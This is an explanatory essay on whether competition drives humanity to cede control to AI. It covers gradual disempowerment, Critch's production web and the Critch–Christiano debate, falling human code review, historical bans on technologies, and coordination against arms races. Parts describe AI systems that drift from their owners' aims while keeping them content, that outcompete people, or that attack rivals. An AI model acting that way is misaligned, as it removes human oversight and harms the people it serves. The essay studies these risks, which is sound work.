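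It is also unclear what the leaders would choose if they did not have to worry about rivals. Amodei and Altman have both called for a slower pace, but in public, where it is easy to support caution. Hockey players could express their views on helmets in a secret ballot, but the heads of AI companies have had no equivalent.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, his office can seek internal messages written before OpenAI made its decisions. Those messages may be better evidence than a public essay of how much OpenAI's leaders feared their rivals and what they wanted for themselves.

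## Handing work and decisions to AI one step at a time

Most organisations that use AI do not develop it. Their managers make decisions such as whether software should answer customers' emails or choose a supplier, which are smaller than the decision to release a powerful model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends the result.

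### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have a less visible influence because institutions cannot work without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders, so even a dictator has to avoid antagonising too many of them. Ideas and customs have only spread through people, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

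AI could make economies, governments and cultures much less dependent on people. If it replaced most human labour, people would lose their wages and therefore matter much less as customers. A government that raised its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If AI systems produced and passed on much of a society's culture, harmful ideas could survive without a healthy human community to sustain them.

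The closest existing example of a state that doesn't depend on its citizens is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its government needs little tax from its citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so it can more easily ignore everyone else. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one despite its oil income, but it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

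An institution that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind faster rivals, and states to face similar pressure from other states. Software is also cheap to copy, while a person takes years to train, and payroll taxes and employment law apply only to people. Expecting automation can speed it up too, because a company that expects AI to do a job in five years has little reason to train someone for it now, and will later have fewer people who could do it.

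One institution might try to repair the damage in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, and the companies could use their profits to lobby for lower payments. In a mild outcome, people would be rich but have little say in how the world developed. In a severe one, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

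Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, and any of the steps might not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, argues that such accounts take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If AI stopped improving while companies and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would keep much of their influence.

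### One company's decisions

A hypothetical freight company shows how the process could begin. The company buys software that proposes a price for each delivery, and an employee checks every price at a cost of £4. An uncaught error costs the company £400 and its customers and drivers another £600. At first the software gets 2% of prices wrong, so each check saves the company £8 on average, twice what it costs.

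A year later, the error rate has fallen to 0.5%. A check now saves the company only £2 and other people £3, so it is still worth more than it costs. But a rival that stops checking can charge £2 less per delivery, and the company soon stops too.

The company then has no reason to train new staff to set prices. It lets the software choose drivers and later negotiate with other companies' software, because customers will not wait for a person to reply. After ten years, the board still has the legal power to overrule the software, but nobody there can price a delivery without it.

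The company might have stopped checking even without rivals, since the checks now cost more than they saved. Competition matters if the owners would otherwise have kept paying for the checks to protect customers and drivers. A law that made the company pay the full £1,000 for each error would bring the checks back, because each check would then save it £5. The law would do less about the lost skills, since no single customer suffers from that loss.

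### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that does managers' jobs, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the web too much to stop it. The web eventually uses up or destroys necessities such as farmland and drinking water.

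Critch then changes who does what, but each version ends the same way. In one variation, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose result barely depends on which agents carry out its parts. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. If AI spreads like this, fixing or closing one company would change little, because another would take over its role. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual AI systems.

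The variations explain the idea but cannot test it, since Critch wrote the same ending for all of them. Someone else could just as easily write a version in which a large country keeps its strict rules and prospers.

### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected that the story doesn't explain why the firms' owners end up with nothing. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as any other. Competition would push it to produce and invest a great deal, but its owners could still decide what to do with the proceeds.

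Owners who spend part of their income on human needs do grow more slowly than a firm that reinvests everything. Christiano thought this handicap was small. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one group reinvests 95%. By his rough estimate, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, because the group keeps

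10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

of its original share. It would also be almost 7,000 times richer than before. But if human needs took half its income, the same formula gives only about 1% of its original share.

Critch replied that an AI can satisfy its owners at each step and still drift away from what they want. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Boards at other firms do the same. Each would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree, and competition law may be an obstacle.

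Christiano considered this a clear case of misaligned AI, because alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep people content from day to day while moving away from what they really want. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, added that honest AI advisers would warn governments of a coming catastrophe, and that a few powerful countries could force everyone to slow down. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

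Both Critch and Christiano thought that better alignment and better cooperation would help. They disagreed mainly about how much work it takes to stay in control. If an AI can learn what its owners want from an occasional conversation, a rival gains little by giving up control. If people have to check a large share of the AI's decisions, Critch's boards have a strong reason to give it up. Christiano wanted to reduce this work through alignment research. Critch expected companies to pay for much of that research anyway, and wanted more researchers to work on how competitors could reach agreements.

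### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers traditionally check one another's code before it goes into a product, so software companies already have to decide how much human checking to keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

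Output did roughly double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed an increase of about 46% to AI by April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

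Human checking did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company's target counted accepted changes, so it did not capture this extra work. There was also no clear sign of worse code, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although He and colleagues note that this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear.

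At this company, an executive in charge of all the engineers decided they should use AI. The study does not record the executive's reasons, so it can't show whether fear of rivals played a part. The decline in human review is closer to a change nobody chose, because it was not part of the order and resulted largely from the growing volume of code. But managers had some control over it, since late in the period the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

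The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI. It set no limit on employees' use of the tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

Other organisations kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as before AI agents began writing code. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the paper weighted the analysis by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Review was less common in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied,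 where 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

### How many firms use AI

Only 17% to 20% of American firms reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms use it more. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment.

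Firms expected the figure to reach 22% within six months. These figures are harder to compare with those for 2025 because the survey question changed. It used to cover the use of AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has covered the use of AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

If the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in six months, as firms expected, the odds that a firm uses AI would be growing by a factor of about 1.65 a year. At that pace, it would take roughly seven more years for 90% of firms to use it. This estimate is crude, because it relies on firms' own forecasts and adoption may speed up or slow down, but it suggests that the change would take years rather than months.

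Employees may be adopting AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Part of the difference between this share and the share of firms using AI arises because large firms employ more people. Some employees may also use AI without their managers deciding that they should.

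These figures show that firms can still survive without AI, but they are weak evidence about the long run, since a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals may take years to fail. A firm that uses AI to draft advertisements is also counted the same way as one that lets AI set its prices.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through existing institutions. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses legal research to illustrate three stages. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Most recent progress has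 been in invention. In slides on the argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

New technology spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, decades after the first power stations opened. The software company partly fits this pattern. Even with unlimited tools and an order from its leaders, it took ten months to double its output, and the gain in its older code was small and statistically uncertain.

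Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. Uber and Cruise abandoned their self-driving car projects after their cars killed or seriously injured pedestrians, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. But a car accident has an obvious victim, and investigators can usually tell whose car was involved. If a profession gradually loses its skills, or voters lose influence, nobody can trace the harm to a particular company on a particular day.

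*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a technology can spread gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is a fair objection to inferring AI's nature from how fast it spreads, but critics still have to explain how AI differs. One answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into others, whereas AI may eventually do almost any mental work better than people. If so, a slow transition could still end with institutions that no longer need people.

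*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that when people hand AI tasks that require skill and wisdom, they weaken the expertise that institutions have built up, so institutions may not remain strong enough to steer AI. For example, a regulator that relied on AI to read companies' safety reports might eventually have no staff who could tell whether the AI had read them correctly.

Slow diffusion helps only if people use the extra time. It gives governments more years to pass laws and lets other firms learn from early failures. But it also makes each step smaller and easier to accept, which is partly why gradual disempowerment is hard to resist.

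### Measuring influence as well as use

A person who uses AI for every task may still control the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a society can depend on AI without being disempowered. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They might keep their formal authority throughout, like the freight company's board.

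*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Because this includes resetting goals, a practical test of control might be whether outcomes still change when people change their minds.

Many of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose track how much AI does, such as its share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes, and the proportion of popular culture it creates. A high number on any of these would be a reason to look more closely, but people could still be getting what they want. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how well democratic procedures influence what governments do, which measures people's influence more directly.

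A company's managers could plant known errors in an AI's work and count how many the human reviewers catch. This would be more informative than counting approvals, since people at the software company approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Managers could also switch the AI off for a week to see whether employees can still do the work, or order a policy change and check whether the AI's decisions follow it.

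By these standards, the software company had probably not lost control. To have people review 89% of pull requests again, it would need them to review about 31% more pull requests than they did in April 2026, which would be expensive but possible. The evidence of lost influence would be stronger if managers wanted to restore human review but found that they would lose their customers by doing so, or that nobody on the staff understood the code well enough.

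People can also lose influence through their own individual use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies such cases in real conversations with language models and distinguishes them from the more lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Competition could link the two. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values, but work faster than people without AI, their work could come to dominate the economy.

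To test the theory on a state, researchers could compare what citizens want with what the government does, before and after the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. A growing gap would support the theory, especially if it appeared in several countries and was larger where taxes on wages had lost most of their importance. If governments kept responding to voters whose work they no longer needed, that would be strong evidence against the theory. No country has yet automated enough of its economy for this test.

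## Technologies that were refused or restricted

If competition leaves people no choice about AI, laws and treaties can at most postpone the result. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, hold this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical limits and economic incentives will lead people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they decide. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

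### The argument from inevitability

Inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

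An essay from Mechanize accepts that governments have restricted some technologies but argues that these cases don't prove much. It says countries could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. The essay considers nuclear weapons a better test, because they have no substitute and many countries built them. It concludes that efforts to stop a technology will fail if the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and it expects AI to do so because AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

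The simultaneous inventions show that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but no government tried to stop it, so they don't show that none could have. The essay's examples of failed restrictions are more relevant. Catholic monarchs censored printers without stopping Protestantism, smugglers took British machine designs abroad, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. But texts, designs and software are easy to copy and hide, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others could have built them.

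Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI. He also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because his company, Workshop Labs, develops AI meant to work for individual people. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. This counts against the idea that every society adopts the efficient solution, but it is weaker evidence about competition, because the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either.

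Drago also objects that the essay narrows its claim from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody developed must not have mattered. As with Dafoe's theory, a fair test needs an independent measure, in this case of what someone would have gained by breaking a restriction.

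### Four cases of restraint

In the table, a defector is a country, company or person that goes ahead while others hold back.

| Technology | What people gave up | Who refused | What a defector could gain | Whether others could see it | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Another way to have children | About 46 countries by law, and most scientists elsewhere | Fame and fees, but no quick national advantage | Rarely, unless the cloner announced it | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
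| Nuclear power | Steady electricity with little air pollution | Italy, Germany and several others | Cheaper or cleaner electricity in some places | Yes, because plants are large and take years to build | Since 1990 in Italy, but some countries have changed their minds |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Cheap coolants, spray propellants and foams | Eventually every country | Lower production costs | Yes, through measurements of the air | Since the late 1980s, with a serious breach after 2012 |
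| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | Most countries, under a 1972 convention | A doubtful military advantage | Seldom | The Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |

Cloning became a practical question in February 1997, when scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Members of Congress proposed a ban within days, but The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that none of the early federal bills became law. Efforts to reach a worldwide agreement stalled because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for research, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. In 2005, the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* reports that less than a quarter of countries have formal bans.

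Laws therefore cannot fully explain the restraint. Cloning was also dangerous and inefficient, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Most people who want children have better options, and a government that wanted to clone gifted soldiers would have to wait almost twenty years for them to grow up. Some interest remains. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* relays a 2026 report that the founders of R3 Bio had discussed growing brainless human clones as replacement bodies, though the company denied intending to create human clones. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that strong competitive pressure has not yet tested the restraint on cloning.

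Nuclear power shows the role of political choice more clearly, because similar countries decided differently. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a report by the research group AI Impacts, compares them. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government proposed new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany closed its last plants in 2023, and France's use of nuclear power did not force Italy or Germany to keep their reactors.

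The United States never banned nuclear power, but it did not commit to a new reactor for nearly three decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes these increases largely to stricter safety rules, which regulators sometimes changed during construction.

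Such restraint can weaken when circumstances change. Belgium repealed its planned nuclear phase-out in 2025. In the United States, the AI race has become a reason to relax nuclear safety rules. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise this in a report for the AI Now Institute.

Every country has agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful because they were cheap, did not burn and were not very toxic. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required large cuts in CFCs, and later amendments required rich countries to phase them out by 1996 and other countries by 2010.

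Countries had unusually good reasons to comply with the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett notes that US government analysts expected the cuts to benefit the United States even if it acted alone, because ozone loss lets in more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits before the treaty and could sell substitutes.

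Some producers still cheated. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from South Korea and Japan. China's government tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The cheating was profitable, but other countries could detect it without permission to inspect any factory, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere.

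Biological weapons are much easier to hide. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that germs added much to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but created no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

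In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but foreign governments could not prove the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until scientists who had worked on it defected, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

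It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons. It never used them in a major war, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really ended their own program. A state may therefore break an agreement even when the real advantage is small, if it suspects its rival of cheating and expects not to be caught.

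### How valuable the refused technologies were

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. By this definition, a company resists temptation if it abandons a product because it might hurt strangers, but not if it does so because the product might bankrupt the company.

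AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate), and vaccine trials in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

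But the people who would have had to act might not have been able to collect these benefits. A vaccine company, for example, would not have earned all the money the world would have saved by ending a pandemic earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Its calculation for American nuclear power illustrates the difficulty. If the United States replaced coal with nuclear power for a fifth of its electricity, and if better regulation made nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, the country would save about $16 billion a year. It would also avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the country would save close to nothing directly and avoid about 2,000 deaths a year. An electricity company choosing between a gas plant and a reactor would therefore have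 little financial reason to build the reactor, even though the public would benefit.

The $20 figure is also debatable. The free-market research institute AIER (2026) blames both technological complexity and government policy for the nuclear industry's poor record. If complexity is the main cause, governments gave up less than AI Impacts estimates.

A technology's value can also depend on earlier decisions about it. At first, the cost of building nuclear reactors fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total capacity doubled. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Drago argues that renewable energy such as solar power, by contrast, received support from governments and investors before it could compete, and that the resulting experience helped make it competitive.

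Policy helped create the economic incentives, which weakens the claim that those incentives fix the path in advance. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, outlines the more general argument that a technology may get an early lead by accident and then keep it because success attracts more investment. He also suggests that inventors may converge on the same technologies, because only a small part of what people could invent may be useful and there may be many routes to it.

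### Which examples each side notices

Both sides choose examples in ways that favour their conclusions. A list of inventions that several people made independently leaves out ideas that nobody pursued, so it cannot show how often people pass up a useful technology.

Collections of refusals have the opposite bias. AI Impacts says it searches for possible cases and then chooses a promising one. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, presents a wide range of abandoned and delayed technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need further analysis. Nobody has counted how many comparable technologies inventors seriously proposed, so these collections can't show how common restraint is. For example, 160 refusals would make restraint normal among 200 proposals but rare among 20,000.

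Collections of refused technologies also include some that were not refused. Japan's firearms often appear in them, although farmers and lords there kept their guns. A better study would take a list of technologies that experts at some past date considered feasible and valuable, then follow all of them. Researchers would have to record the expected gains before learning which technologies succeeded. This would also answer Drago's complaint about unfalsifiability.

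### Grace's case for slowing AI

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks people give up on restraint too easily. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that caution has slowed, including gene editing of people and much medical research. For decades, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace takes this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

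She also argues that coordination doesn't always require a treaty. Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar restrictions on risky research, and people often avoid doing things that would cause them to lose their reputation. Any developer who understands that an AI system would probably kill its owner has a selfish reason not to build it.

Grace uses a simple game to show how much depends on this danger. Each of two players can build a weapon at a cost of 1. If only one builds, that player takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance, d, that both players lose 10 and nobody takes anything. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of

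−1 − 10d + 10(1 − d) = 9 − 20d,

which is better than the zero from holding back only if d is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10d and holding back is worth −10, so joining the race pays until d reaches 90%. Grace works out the case where d is 50%, in which each player does best by copying the other. The thresholds follow from her numbers.

Her numbers are only illustrative, and human extinction would be much worse than losing a contest. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should build only if d is below about 8%. The other threshold stays at 90%, because a player who holds back while the rival builds faces the same danger. In the wide range between these thresholds, both racing and restraint are stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. Persuading developers that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to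 ensure restraint.

Grace thinks that even a temporary slowdown could be valuable, because a few extra years would give researchers time to work on safety and governments time to change their minds. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible, so someone could accept their argument that the long-run outcome is inevitable and still want more time to prepare. They oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures.

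### How advanced AI compares

The four cases suggest no single requirement for lasting restraint. Cloning is easy to hide, but few people have had much reason to do it. Companies could profit by making banned CFCs, but other countries could detect the gas and most customers had substitutes. Nuclear power also had substitutes, and a country that refused it did not risk conquest. The ban on biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union, where leaders distrusted a powerful rival and could keep their programme secret.

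Advanced AI probably offers a defector much more than any of these technologies did. Its owners can sell it, use it in their own research and adapt it for war, so they can collect more of its value than the builder of a nuclear plant. A comment in the online discussion *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a developer can train and release a model within a year and may recover the cost a few years later, which makes it harder to win support for strict rules. AI that only assists people might serve as a substitute, as Drago hopes, though he accepts that he can't guarantee it will be competitive. But Barnett and colleagues argue that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present.

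The danger could reduce the value of defecting, but only if developers believe in it. The pauses of 2026 showed that companies will stop some work for weeks after their own systems cause trouble. Giving up a profitable technology for decades would be a much greater sacrifice.

Large training runs are easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax, because they need buildings full of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and equipment from a small number of suppliers. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise. To find out, inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the company's records.

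Detection may also become harder over time. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 days on 100,000 chips. A cheat with 10,000 chips, which might be easier to hide, would need 1,000 days. But if better methods halved the necessary computing every year, then after four years the smaller facility could finish in about two months. An agreement that monitored only the largest data centres would gradually stop working.

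For now, only a few companies can train the most capable models. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would cause a substantial slowdown, although she says she has little evidence for this. In her notes, she quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that two years after the leading developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. If he is right, restraint will require more people to agree each year.

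A restriction on AI might also need to work more reliably than the earlier ones did. The illegal CFC-11 was a small fraction of what the world had once emitted, so the ozone layer could continue to recover after the breach. Each additional nuclear plant adds roughly the same amount of waste and accident risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban that stopped almost every developer could still fail.

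## Whether competition will decide the long-run future

A restriction on a technology can last for decades and still fail later, because each new generation of governments and companies has to keep it. Assadi identifies three things that could hold competition back for much longer: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. Without at least one of them, he argues, the world will have an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes it in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

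### World government

Assadi defines a world government as the only body with a legitimate right to use force anywhere people live, including in space. It could ban a practice that gives its adopters an advantage, so nobody would have to adopt it to keep up. In an interview with Hear This Idea, he gives the example of territory in space. A world government could assign territory and take it back from groups that broke the rules, instead of leaving it to whoever gave up the most to expand quickly.

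The past can support opposite forecasts. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, and if that trend continued, it would end in a single world government. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. If the Earth can support life for another billion years, a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a thousandth of that time.

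Countries might create a world government voluntarily by letting international bodies use force, or one country might conquer the rest. AI could make conquest easier. An AI that did AI research might improve itself faster and faster, and the country that owned it might pull far ahead. But several countries could speed up at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

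Assadi compares this possibility with the Industrial Revolution, which took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take the United States or China from 15% to 95%. That would be a much larger change than Britain's. British output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require relative growth of about 108-fold.

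Wealth might not be enough for conquest. North Korea is about a twentieth as rich as South Korea, but it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. Conversely, a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might dominate the others without being much richer.

AI could also help a world government last. People's values change partly because each generation dies and its successors disagree with it. AI systems don't have to age, and their owners could copy or reset them if their goals began to drift. A government that relied on such systems to make and enforce its rules might keep the same aims indefinitely. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had once chosen those aims, but that group could be very small.

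### Coordination without a world government

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler forcing them to. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share natural resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved to the next one each day. The system needed no police, because anyone who fished in the wrong place was taking fish from a particular person, who had a strong reason to object.

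States find this harder, for reasons the political scientist James Fearon set out in a 1995 paper on the causes of war. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed land in that proportion and avoid the losses of a war. But the stronger state might use its new land to become stronger still and then demand the rest. If it can't make a believable promise not to, the weaker state may prefer to fight now. States may also disagree about who would win, because a state may have to reveal where its weapons are to prove its strength.

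Better technology could ease both problems. Inspectors might use cryptography to confirm how many warheads a country has without learning anything else about them. Rivals might deposit money with a neutral party, which would keep it if they broke the agreement. More speculatively, they could jointly build AI-controlled machines to enforce a treaty.

Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machines. In 2015, the organisers of a programming contest asked for software that appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly approved fakes, and contestants found ways to write it. Stricter programming languages might have prevented the winning trick, but people could still misunderstand what a correct program was for.

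Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could read one another's code and change their own code to make promises binding. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains.

Greater wealth might also make rivals less willing to fight. Suppose two people are equally rich, and the winner of a fight takes everything while the loser dies. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and dying is as bad as living on $100. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is more than 77% when they have $1,000 each, or more than 96% when they have $1 billion each.

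This result depends on how people value money. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally and its own destruction at zero would attack whenever its chance of winning exceeded 50%, no matter how rich it already was.

### A strong advantage for defenders

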